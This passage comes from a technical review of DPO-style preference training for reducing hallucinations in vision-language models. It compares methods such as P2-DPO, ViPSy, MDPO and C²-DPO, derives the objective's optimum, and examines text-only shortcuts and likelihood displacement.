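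In their other type of pair, the rejected response comes from a noisy image and the chosen one comes from the clean image with contrastive decoding. This time they train on the noisy image, so the model learns to give the clean-image answer when the picture is poor. With mild noise, this may make the model more robust. If the noise has destroyed the relevant detail, training rewards the model for stating details that the image no longer shows.

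The 5,733 raw pairs came from the images and questions in a human-labelled dataset, without using the labels. A filter removed 287 pairs whose responses were unusually improbable or differed too much in probability. The researchers later had another language model check the raw pairs using the human answers. It judged that in 510 of them (8.9%) the chosen response was poor or worse than the rejected one. The filter had removed 236 of these, so about 5% of the pairs used in training were still suspect.

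P2-DPO reduced the share of descriptions containing hallucinations on AMBER, an image-description benchmark, from 36.4% to 26.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL models, it reduced the share from 29.0% to 24.9% with 7 billion parameters and from 39.1% to 38.2% with 3 billion. Removing either type of pair raised hallucination by at least four points in the LLaVA experiments.

*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) builds preference pairs without degrading the input. Its method, ViPSy, has the model caption an image several times, and an image generator turns each caption into a new picture. A larger model compares these pictures with the original and lists the objects that recur. The model being trained then receives the original image and this list, and writes eight descriptions. The larger model picks the best-grounded description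 as the chosen response and the worst-grounded as the rejected one. During DPO, the model receives the original image without the list.

Both responses therefore come from an *enriched* input. Nam and Jeong object to distorted-image pairs because they think the distortions produce responses the model would rarely give to the real image, so training corrects mistakes the model rarely makes. The P2-DPO paper claims the opposite for its own pairs because the model wrote every response. Both positions are partly right. A remark that the picture is black does come from the model, but the model would almost never make it about a photograph of a banana. P2-DPO's mild distortions avoid this problem, and its chosen and rejected responses had almost the same probability under the starting model.

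ViPSy's ablation supports emphasizing the model's natural outputs. The full method lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination score, averaged over two benchmarks, from 25.24 to 3.72. When other models wrote the eight descriptions, the score fell only to between 11.22 and 16.00. Without the list of objects, it fell to 7.14, so 84% of the improvement came from having a judge sort the model's ordinary responses. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method lowered the average only from 9.48 to 8.16 because there was much less hallucination to remove.

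AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B allow a rough comparison across methods. The POVID figure comes from Nam and Jeong, and the others from each method's own paper.

| Method | Hallucination before (%) | Hallucination after (%) | Outside help with the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 36.8 | 28.7 | Reference answers, GPT-4V errors |
| P2-DPO | 36.4 | 26.7 | None for the labels |
| NaPO (noise-aware loss) | 36.4 | 20.7 | Existing judged pairs |
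| ViPSy | 36.8 | 9.6 | A larger model as judge |

The methods that rely on judged pairs have the two lowest rates. For NaPO, DPO on the judged pairs alone reached 23.4%, so the masked-input pairs and the new loss together account for 2.7 points of the improvement. Results for the same method can differ by more than that between studies. On another benchmark, Object HalBench, Nam and Jeong report a hallucination rate of 31.6% for POVID, while the NaPO paper reports 48.1%.

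### What the training would converge to

In these experiments, training stopped after a few passes through a limited set of pairs. The derivation below shows what the objective rewards when taken to its limit. It does not come from any of the papers above and uses only the DPO loss and a description of how the pairs arise.

Let *p*<sub>full</sub>(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to the full input, and *p*<sub>deg</sub>(*y*) the probability that it gives *y* to the degraded input. Each pair consists of one independent sample from each. Take two different answers, *a* and *b*. The probability of drawing *a* as chosen and *b* as rejected is *p*<sub>full</sub>(*a*) *p*<sub>deg</sub>(*b*), and the probability of the reverse is *p*<sub>full</sub>(*b*) *p*<sub>deg</sub>(*a*). Among all pairs made up of these two answers, the share in which *a* is the chosen one is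 therefore

$$\frac{p_{\text{full}}(a)\,p_{\text{deg}}(b)}{p_{\text{full}}(a)\,p_{\text{deg}}(b) + p_{\text{full}}(b)\,p_{\text{deg}}(a)} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \quad \text{where } r(y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y)}{p_{\text{deg}}(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which each item has a score and the difference between two items' scores determines how often one beats the other. DPO assumes that preferences follow this model. Here they follow it exactly, with the log-ratio as the score.

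DPO in effect predicts which answer in each pair is the chosen one. It gives *a* the probability σ(β[*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)]), and its loss is lowest when this matches the true share. So β[*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)] must equal *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) for every pair of answers, which means that *g*(*y*) is *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant. Since *g* is the log of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's, and the reference model with the full input is *p*<sub>full</sub>,

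$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p_{\text{full}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y)}{p_{\text{deg}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as contrastive decoding with a weight of 1/β, applied to whole responses.

The result assumes that the two responses are independent samples and that any answer possible with one input is also possible with the other. It also assumes that the model can assign any probabilities to the answers to each question without affecting other questions, and that training continues on an unlimited supply of pairs until the loss can fall no further.

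At β = 0.1, the value in the SeVa, NaPO and P2-DPO experiments, the exponent is 10. In case A this works very well. The image made "green" nine times as probable, nine to the tenth power is about 3.5 billion, and the model ends up answering "green" practically every time. In case B, where the banana is ripe and yellow, the same formula gives:

| Case B: answer | Start | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
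|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow (correct) | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.000001 |
| brown | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.994 |
| green | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.006 |

The model initially assigns the highest probability to the correct answer, but after training it assigns almost all the probability to a wrong one. A larger β weakens the effect, but "brown" still becomes more likely than "yellow" at any β below about 2.1.

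Counting pairs shows why. Out of 1,000 pairs in case B, 545 contain the same answer twice, usually "yellow". These have no effect on training because the bracket in the loss is always zero, and SeVa's filter would drop them anyway. In the other 455, "yellow" is the rejected answer 340 times and the chosen answer only 90 times. "Brown" is chosen over "yellow" in 255 pairs, and "yellow" over "brown" in 60. The model answers "yellow" twice as often as "brown" on the full input, but it answers "yellow" even more often on the degraded input. The objective depends only on this difference between inputs, so it rewards any answer that is more common on the full input than on the degraded one, whether or not the answer is correct.

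The outcome can change considerably if the engineer records the model's single most probable answer instead of drawing one at random. A pair then survives only if the image changes that answer. In cases A and B, the most probable answer is "yellow" for both inputs, so both pairs disappear. The case B pair therefore does no harm, but the model also learns nothing from case A, which seemed the most promising.

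If the chosen responses come from another source, the model learns a different preference. The same derivation applies, with that source's distribution replacing *p*<sub>full</sub> inside the brackets. With POVID's reference answers, the score includes every difference between LLaVA's training data and the rejected text. With STIC, it includes the effect of a step-by-step prompt on length and layout. The model can often use such differences to lower the loss without making more use of the image.

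Real training runs stay far from the optimum. SeVa made one pass through about 8,000 pairs, with one pair per question, so training did not include the hundreds of comparisons per question that the calculation assumes. With a single pair for a question, the loss has no finite optimum, since it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. The small number and size of the updates limit the change, as does the effect that learning about one question has on the answers to others. The formula therefore gives the direction in which training pushes the model but does not predict the result, and more training on the same kind of pairs is not necessarily better, particularly on questions that the model already answers correctly without the image.

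### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, as *MDPO* reported. Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*. The gradient for one pair helps to explain it, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes it as

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -c\,\big[\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y_w) - \nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(y_l)\big], \quad \text{with } c > 0.$$

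Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both changes are made to the same weights, so when the two responses have much in common, lowering one tends to lower the other. When both fall, the lost probability has to go to other responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* found that, in a small language model, it concentrated on outputs the model was already confident about.

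In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), training a language model to refuse unsafe requests made it less likely to refuse, because probability moved from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two responses are similar in the model's internal representations, and filtering out the most similar pairs prevented it. This is a concern for POVID, which deliberately keeps the rejected response close to the chosen one so that the training signal falls on the words that are wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several other studies also attribute this displacement of probability to similar pairs, although they measure similarity differently. It adds that displacement can be especially harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and probability that leaves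 them mostly goes to wrong ones.

For the four-step procedure, a fall in the average is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that links the change in the chosen response's likelihood to a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The argument applies exactly when the chosen responses are samples from the reference model, as they are here:

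$$\sum_y p_{\text{full}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{full}}(y)} = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\big) \le 0.$$

The left side is the average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses. A divergence is never negative, so any change to the model lowers this average. The model already matched the distribution of its own responses, so it can only move away from it.

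This makes the average a poor guide to whether training is going well. At the optimum, it falls by about 14 in case A, where the model ends up right, but only by about 7.9 in case B, where the model ends up wrong. It falls so far in case A because half of the "chosen" responses there say "yellow", and training has rightly made them very unlikely. Detecting displacement requires tracking the probability of answers known to be correct.

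The decline also tends to continue once it has begun. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first pass through the data became still less probable in each of the next three. The paper proposes a modified loss that pulls a chosen response's probability back towards its original value more strongly the further it has fallen. With that loss, the figure was 4.21%.

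The simpler remedy is the extra term in STIC, which directly raises the chosen response's probability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with a similar term and found that it largely suppressed the decline, although the model still got worse at some tasks outside its training. When the chosen responses are the model's own full-input samples, the term is smallest at *p*<sub>full</sub>, so it pulls the model back towards its starting point. This limits both the drift towards "brown" in case B and the shift to "green" in case A.

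## How a model can satisfy the pairs without using the image

If the chosen and rejected responses differ in tone, length or hedging, or if the rejected ones mention a missing image, the model can lower the DPO loss by learning these differences in the text, without using the image.

A little algebra shows why. Let *h*(*y*) be a score that depends only on the text of a response, and suppose training changes the model to

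$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{h(y)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then *g*(*y*) = *h*(*y*) − log *Z*(*x*). Both responses in a pair share the same input, so *Z*(*x*) cancels and the DPO loss depends only on β[*h*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *h*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)], which doesn't involve the image.

Suppose every rejected response says the picture is black or missing and no chosen response does. At β = 0.1, lowering the log-probability of such remarks by 10 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31, and lowering it by 50 reduces the loss to 0.007. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes, because the model rarely made such remarks about them anyway.

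The rule can also depend on the question (for example, "avoid 'yellow' when the question mentions bananas") without changing the algebra. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about slides of human tissue. The question alone makes some answers likelier than others, so a model can lower its DPO loss by learning which answers to expect, without using the slide.

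Short training runs probably favour such rules. The previous section derived the optimum for each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that discourages remarks about missing pictures helps with every pair that contains such a remark, while learning the colour of one banana helps with very few pairs.

### A training run on blind responses

Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way. They started with 5,045 questions from outside their evaluation set and kept the 3,087 that their rule placed in the visual sycophancy group. Each pair ranked the model's response to the photograph above its response to a black image. They made three passes through the pairs with β set to 0.1.

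| Measurement on the 1,000 evaluation questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the photograph (%) | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| Invents an answer about a black image (%) | 45.8 | 99.7 |
| Rise in a fixed refusal sentence's score when a black image replaces the photograph | 3.85 | 9.04 |
| Lead of the model's own response over that sentence on the black image | 1.42 | 4.00 |

The last two rows are average log-probabilities per token. The model answered only ten fewer questions correctly out of 1,000, which could be chance, but it rarely refused anymore to answer questions about black images.

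Hong and Quan argue that the model memorised the preferred text, and that training on outputs changed which response wins without changing how the model uses the image. Their second run also seems to have taught the model a habit of wording. This time the chosen responses were successful step-by-step answers and the rejected ones were the model's original wrong answers. Accuracy rose by 24 points on questions that need outside knowledge, but fell from 85.4% to 46.3% on questions about whether an object is present. The model had become generally cautious, apparently because "no" seemed the safer answer.

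Another possible explanation for the first run is that training punished the right behaviour. This is an inference from Hong and Quan's later correction, and they do not propose it themselves. The rule that selected the pairs counted refusals as fabrications. On the evaluation set, it placed 72.4% of this model's cases in the sycophancy group, and refusals made up 46.9 of those percentage points, or about 65% of the group. If the training questions had a similar mix, roughly 2,000 of the 3,087 rejected responses correctly said that the picture was black.

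The last two rows of the table fit the explanation that training made refusals less likely when a photograph was present and that this effect spread to black images. Adding the two rows gives the refusal sentence's score with the photograph, measured from the same starting point (the model's own response to the black image). That score fell from −5.27 to −13.04, while the sentence's score on the black image fell from −1.42 to −4.00. If the model's confidence in its own responses stayed about the same, the sentence became more than 2,000 times less likely per token with the photograph and about 13 times less likely with the black image. This evidence is not conclusive, because memorising a narrow range of preferred text would also make other sentences less likely.

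A rerun could decide between the two explanations. It would involve reading the 3,087 blind responses to separate invented answers from refusals, then training two copies of the model on the same number of pairs, about 1,000 each. The first copy would have invented answers as negatives, and the second would have refusals. If the first copy also invented answers about nearly every black image, refusals among the negatives could not be the main cause. If its rate stayed near 46% while the second copy's rose towards 100%, the refusals would be the cause. A third copy, given ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses alone, would show whether memorising them is enough without any negatives.

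### Training with the images deleted

A more general test is to delete the images from the training data and see whether the result changes. Wang and colleagues did this in the *MDPO* experiment mentioned earlier, training Bunny-v1.0-3B on pairs from an existing preference dataset and scoring the results on MMHalBench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6.

DPO with the images raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28 and lowered the hallucination rate from 58% to 56%. DPO without the images did about as well or slightly better. Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO often learns preferences that don't depend on the image.

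However, the gain with images was only 0.17 points, so there was little improvement to attribute to the images. When Wang and colleagues used the same pairs with a loss that also compares images, the score rose to 2.96. On questions that contain a false statement about the picture, it rose from 0.83 to 4.17, compared with 1.50 for ordinary DPO. The pairs evidently contained useful visual information that ordinary DPO left mostly unused. Giving DPO more pairs did not help.

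Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured how well text alone separates preference pairs. They trained reward models, which score each response, on three datasets with and without the images. The figures below are the percentage of held-out pairs from the same dataset in which the chosen response scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Dataset | Images in training and testing | No images at any stage | Images in training only |
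|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 85.5 | 84.3 |

The last column shows that a model trained with images can still learn a preference that hardly needs them. These preferences also transferred poorly to other datasets, where the models trained with images averaged 68.1%, compared with 91.4% on their own datasets. In one such test, the model trained on POVID scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

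Li and colleagues then divided the pairs from unfamiliar datasets according to whether a text-only model ranked them correctly. The models with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong, so they had learned much the same rule as the text-only model even though they had the images.

These results show that a dataset designed to improve the use of images can contain an almost perfect text-only rule. DPO could learn such a rule too, because reward models train on the same kind of loss. The results don't show what DPO learns from blind responses, because the models tested were reward models and POVID's rejected responses contained errors that GPT-4V had inserted.

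Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training a text-only model alongside the main one and giving each pair the weight

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}},$$

where the two terms are the losses of the text-only model and the main model on that pair. Pairs that the text-only model finds easy count for less. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell by about one point.

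### How the text gives the rejected response away

Response length is one clue, but it doesn't explain most of the text-only accuracy. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the chosen response was longer as often as the rejected one, their text-only models became only slightly less accurate. They also noticed that rejected responses in POVID often included descriptive details the question had not asked for. A model can learn to penalize such details without checking whether they are true.

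In *VaPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) tried to remove differences in style and length by having GPT-4o change only the relevant fact in a correct answer, such as "four planes" to "six planes". The two responses in a VaPR pair differ by an average of 6 word edits and 3 tokens in length. In POVID the figures are 30 and 16. In CSR, a dataset of responses written by the model being trained, they are 97 and 27, so using a model's own outputs does not guarantee that the two responses look alike.

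During DPO, the share of POVID pairs ranked correctly quickly reached 100%, while the share of VaPR pairs rose more gradually. Wadhawan and colleagues suspect that the POVID model was learning from response length and style. Fast progress on the training pairs may therefore indicate that a model isn't using the image, though it could also mean that the visual differences were easy to detect.

Editing can also introduce clues about which response is the negative. If GPT-4o usually changed colours to blue, for example, the model being trained could learn to avoid the word "blue" without checking the image. To prevent this, Wadhawan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of replacements it had used often and told it to avoid them when changing colours and numbers.

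Research on search engines shows how strong such clues can become. A search model learns to score documents by their relevance to a query, using irrelevant documents as negatives. These usually come from a real collection, but *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tests negatives written by a language model. It measures ranking quality on four test sets with a standard score from 0 to 100. Models trained with real negatives scored between 55.88 and 77.15, while those trained with generated negatives alone scored close to zero on three test sets and 6.82 on the fourth. A simple mixture of the two kinds did worse than real negatives alone on three of the four.

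To find out why, Zhang and colleagues tracked how much each kind of negative contributed to the loss of a model trained on the mixture. Early in training, a generated document contributed 1.34 times as much as a real one. By the end, it contributed less than 0.5% as much, because the model had learned to reject generated documents. Generated documents still caused large updates, but the updates pointed less and less towards separating relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise machine-written text by its "fingerprint".

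In the search experiment, a machine wrote the negatives and people wrote the real documents. When the same model writes both responses in a preference pair, authorship can't be used to identify the rejected one, but traces of the degraded input still can. Remarks about a black picture are the clearest example. STIC's "likely skiing or snowboarding" and POVID's "pixel" are subtler.

### Suppressing the prior without seeing better

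Even if the blind and full-input responses matched in style, a model could still satisfy the pairs with a rule that uses only the text. Suppose the rejected response is the model's most probable answer without the image, and the engineer drops pairs whose two answers match. In every remaining pair, the question alone makes the rejected answer more likely than the chosen one. A model can therefore satisfy all the pairs by learning to prefer whichever answer is less likely given the question.

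This rule can even improve accuracy. Dividing each answer's full-input probability by its probability without the image, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the following for the two invented bananas:

| Correct answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: green | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Case B: yellow | 0.60 | 0.12 |

In case A, the model was already getting information from the image, and weakening the prior let that information determine the answer. The model extracts no more from the image than before. In case B, it answers "brown", as it would at the optimum derived earlier.

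Something similar had already happened with older models that chose from a fixed list of answers. HINT and SCR trained such models to rely on the parts of an image that people had marked as relevant. Both methods greatly improved accuracy on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers change between training and testing. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training but directed the models to irrelevant or random parts of the image.

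| Image regions used in training | HINT: test accuracy (%) | SCR: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Training with irrelevant regions worked as well as training with relevant ones. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the training helped by making the models forget which answers were common in the training data. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQA v2, where the same answers are common in the training and test data, training with the relevant regions lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

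A deliberately crude method confirmed this. It penalised the model for giving any answer, right or wrong, on a random 1% of the training examples. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9%, about the same as the methods that used human markings.

Models trained on the relevant regions were more likely to base correct answers on the right part of the image, but even then only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's passed a check for this. The difference was not visible in test accuracy.

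Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, give a reason not to dismiss these methods altogether. The older models received only a list of objects that another program had detected in the image. In GQA, only 30% of the training questions came with all the objects needed to answer them. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects during training and tested only on questions with complete information. VisFIS, a related method, then improved accuracy by 6.3 points on a test with changed answer frequencies, compared with 0.9 points under the usual conditions.

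Newer models receive the image directly, but they can still miss details. *PEA-DPO* (Wu, Wang and He, 2026) reports that models often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with critical content removed. This is harder than detecting a completely black image, which Hong and Quan's classifiers did almost perfectly. If a model cannot pick up the detail that separates two responses, a text-only rule may be all it can learn from the pair.

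### Reconciling the failures with the benchmark gains

These methods have still produced sizeable gains. SeVa improved scores on MM-Vet, and POVID reduced how often descriptions mention absent objects. A text-only rule could account for part of these gains, since a longer answer may get a higher score from a judge, and a description that names fewer objects has fewer chances to name a wrong one.

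Wadhawan and colleagues tested POVID's version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on a wider range of benchmarks. It gained 5.3 points on a set of open-ended questions but only 0.2 on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations, and 0.4 on NaturalBench. Each NaturalBench item combines one question with two images that have different correct answers, so a model that ignores the images cannot get both right. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gains were smallest where the answer depended most on the picture. VaPR's own training showed the same pattern, with gains of 11.4, 0.8 and 1.8 points respectively.

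Training on SeVa's pairs with the images deleted would be the most direct way to measure how much of its gain on MM-Vet comes from text. If the score rose by nearly as much without images, most of the improvement would come from text. Training a text-only classifier on the pairs beforehand takes less compute and shows whether a shortcut exists, but not whether a model trained with DPO will learn it.

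Accuracy with a blank image, or the *blind score*, is also useful. In their pathology study, Zhang and colleagues combine it with ordinary accuracy in a measure they call evidence-weighted accuracy:

$$\text{EWA} = \text{Acc}_{\text{image}} \times \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{image}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}}\right).$$

The fraction is the share of the possible improvement over the blind score that the image provides. SlideChat, a pathology model, answered 44.7% of one set of questions correctly with the slides and 41.0% without them, which gives an EWA of 2.8%. Zhang and colleagues built that set by removing questions that three general models, voting together, could answer without an image. Removing those questions automatically lowers the three models' blind scores, so EWA is better suited to comparing one model before and after training than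 to ranking different models. EWA can also be misleading after training, because suppressing the prior lowers the blind score and raises EWA even if accuracy with the image stays the same.

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, compare preferences instead of answers. Let *m*(*x*) = β[*g*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *g*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)] be the strength of the trained model's preference for the chosen response, given input *x*. Their measure, contextual preference gain, is

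$$m(\text{full input}) - m(\text{degraded input}).$$

This is exactly zero for any rule that uses only the question and the responses, including the rule that suppresses the prior, because removing the context does not change *m*. Ko and colleagues found values close to zero for DPO and two of its variants, and models with higher values hallucinated less. However, they removed only a caption that accompanied the image. The image was still there and may have contained everything in the caption, so these results do not show that DPO ignored the image. Repeating the measurement with the image removed would test that more directly.

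Zhang and colleagues check a model's answers directly with counterfactual pairs of slides, where one slide shows a finding such as dead tissue and the other does not. They use two measurements. *Sensitivity* is the total change in the probabilities of the possible answers between the two slides. A model that reacts to differences in staining can also score highly, so *directional accuracy* covers only cases where the answer changes and one of the two answers is correct for the slide with the finding. It is the share of those cases in which the model gives that answer for the slide with the finding. If the changes were unrelated to the finding, it would be 50%.

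Sensitivity and directional accuracy can still overrate a model that has only suppressed its prior. If the green and ripe bananas are treated as a counterfactual pair, with "brown" counted as "other" in case A, suppressing the prior raises sensitivity from 0.70 to 1.08. The model now answers "green" for the green banana and "brown" for the ripe one, and directional accuracy counts this as a success because the model gave "green" for the right picture. The original model answered "yellow" both times. Each version gets one banana right, so a metric that requires both answers to be correct, such as NaturalBench's group score, would show no improvement.

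## Keeping the answer fixed and changing the input

In input contrast, the model scores one response twice, with the original image and with a degraded copy, and training widens the gap between the scores. The wording is the same both times, so a rule based only on the text can't widen the gap. A preference for long or confident answers, or for answers that avoid the word "yellow", adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out.

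Wang and colleagues built their method, MDPO, on this idea after finding that DPO did about as well with the images deleted. To write down the loss, let *g* from the DPO loss depend on the image *v* as well as the response *y*:

$$g(y, v) = \log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid v, q) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v, q).$$

As before, *q* is the question, *p*<sub>new</sub> comes from the model in training and *p*<sub>ref</sub> from its frozen copy. With *v*′ as the degraded image and *y*<sub>w</sub> as the chosen response, the image loss is

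$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w, v) - g(y_w, v')]\big).$$

Rearranging the bracket gives the log-ratio of *y*<sub>w</sub> under the trained model minus its log-ratio under the frozen one. The loss therefore falls when the chosen response depends more on the image than it did before training.

The gap can also widen while both probabilities fall, so MDPO adds an *anchor* term:

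$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,g(y_w, v) - \delta\big).$$

Here δ is a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set to 0. The term pushes the chosen response's probability, given the original image, above its starting value. The full MDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image loss and the anchor, with equal weights.

Input contrast needs a correct chosen response. In case B, where the banana is ripe, the chosen answer would be "yellow", and the image loss would make "yellow" more probable with the photograph, which response contrast failed to do. But if the chosen answers were sampled from the model's own full-input responses, half of them in case A would be "yellow", and training would associate that answer with a photograph of a green banana. MDPO avoids most of this problem by taking its responses from an existing dataset of judged pairs.

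### What MDPO changed

Wang and colleagues made three passes through the Bunny training pairs, with β set to 0.1. DPO used the same data and settings.

| Bunny-v1.0-3B | Before | DPO | MDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score (0 to 6) | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 |
| Object HalBench: responses that mention an absent object (%) | 43.0 | 44.3 | 27.0 |
| Object HalBench: mentioned objects that are absent (%) | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
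| AMBER: real objects that the description covers (%) | 75.6 | 74.1 | 67.4 |

The last row is worse for the MDPO model, which mentions fewer of the objects that are in the picture. Mentioning fewer objects by itself lowers the risk of naming one that is absent. That can't fully explain the drop in errors, because the share of mentioned objects that are absent also fell. But the model may have mainly left out objects it was unsure about, rather than recognizing objects better.

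The MMHalBench gain is also concentrated in one category, questions with false statements about the picture, which accounts for about half of MDPO's lead over DPO. The test has only 96 questions, twelve in each of eight categories. On questions about attributes such as colour, the score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with MDPO.

LLaVA-1.5-7B improved less. Switching from DPO to MDPO raised its MMHalBench score from 2.14 to 2.39 and reduced the share of responses that mention an absent object from 49.0% to 35.7%. Human experts also compared the two Bunny models' answers on MMHalBench. They preferred DPO's answer on 11% of questions, and either preferred MDPO's or saw no difference on the other 89%.

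The image loss and the anchor improve the score more together than their separate gains would suggest. Without either, the method is plain DPO and scores 2.28. Adding only the anchor raises the score to 2.36, and adding only the image loss raises it to 2.50. Adding both raises it to 2.96, a gain more than twice the sum of the separate gains. One possible explanation is that the anchor stops the model from widening the gap simply by lowering both probabilities, which may make the image loss more effective, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

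In *MCM-DPO*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6-7B to write alt-text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind users. They scored the output with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written text. On Pinterest posts, DPO scored 157.7, MDPO 183.9 and their own method 208.0. Their method adds several more comparisons, including one that keeps the alt-text and the image fixed and swaps the accompanying post for someone else's.

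### Image-DPO and context-calibrated DPO

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, propose Image-DPO, which trains on examples that each contain one question, one answer, a good image and a bad image, with no rejected response. The model being trained picks an image generator or editor, writes the instructions for it, and then writes a question and answer about the resulting image. The bad image is a blurred, pixelated or edited version of the good one.

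Luo and colleagues also built a test, ViLP, with 300 questions that each come with three images. Every question opens with a statement that suggests the usual answer. One image fits that answer and two contradict it, for example by showing a soccer ball in the shape of a torus. People got about 98% right and GPT-4o got 66.17%. They report that Image-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 and Cambrian, another open model, and beat other self-training methods on ViLP. They also prove that their loss is an upper bound on the objective that older preference methods optimise with reinforcement learning. The proof assumes that the good image suits the answer better than the bad one, which may not hold if, for example, the answer is that a banana is green and the blurred image still shows its colour.

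Ko and colleagues compare preferences instead of single responses. They turn their measure, contextual preference gain, into a training objective called C²-DPO. With *m*(*x*) as the strength of the model's preference for the chosen response on the full input *x*, and *x*′ as the degraded input, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m(x)\big) \;-\; \lambda_c \log\sigma\big(m(x) - m(x')\big) \;-\; \lambda_u \log\sigma\big(m(x')\big).$$

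The first term is ordinary DPO. The middle term rewards a stronger preference with the context than without it. The last term keeps the chosen response ahead even without the context. Ko and colleagues point out that the model could otherwise widen the difference "degenerately" by lowering *m*(*x*′). The weights λ<sub>c</sub> and λ<sub>u</sub> lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

In most of their experiments, the context is again the caption. Absent objects appeared in 2.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's Object HalBench responses after DPO with captions and in 1.6% after C²-DPO. If they used the benchmark's usual 300 prompts, the difference is about three responses. The rate was 6.0% after ordinary DPO without captions, so the captions account for most of the improvement.

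The researchers also tried degrading the image while keeping the caption. This made little difference on Object HalBench (1.6% without the image, 1.7% with a noisy one). On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 18.2% without the image and 18.1% with a noisy one, higher than the 17.5% for DPO with captions and the 16.1% for C²-DPO with the caption removed. Ko and colleagues suggest that removing the image takes away what the answer should be based on. The remaining caption may also have stated the answer, in which case the model's preference for the chosen response should not weaken much when the image is degraded. These experiments support the method much better for captions than for images.

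The same loss works on text alone. Ko and colleagues made the degraded input by deleting the user's whole request, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, rose from 24.1% to 25.9%.

### How much of the image to spoil

If the degraded image still shows the relevant fact, the chosen response is correct for both images, so the label is wrong. If it shows nothing, the model can tell the two images apart without using any detail. Four papers compared ways of degrading the image while keeping the rest of their method the same.

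*CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combines an image loss like MDPO's with DPO on whole responses, changed segments and single tokens. It adds noise to the image in small steps, as is done when training image generators. MCM-DPO uses the same noise. PEA-DPO (Feng and colleagues) makes 30 versions of the image, each with a random 9% masked, and keeps the one that CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors, places furthest from the original. The row "no image loss" shows the same method without that loss.

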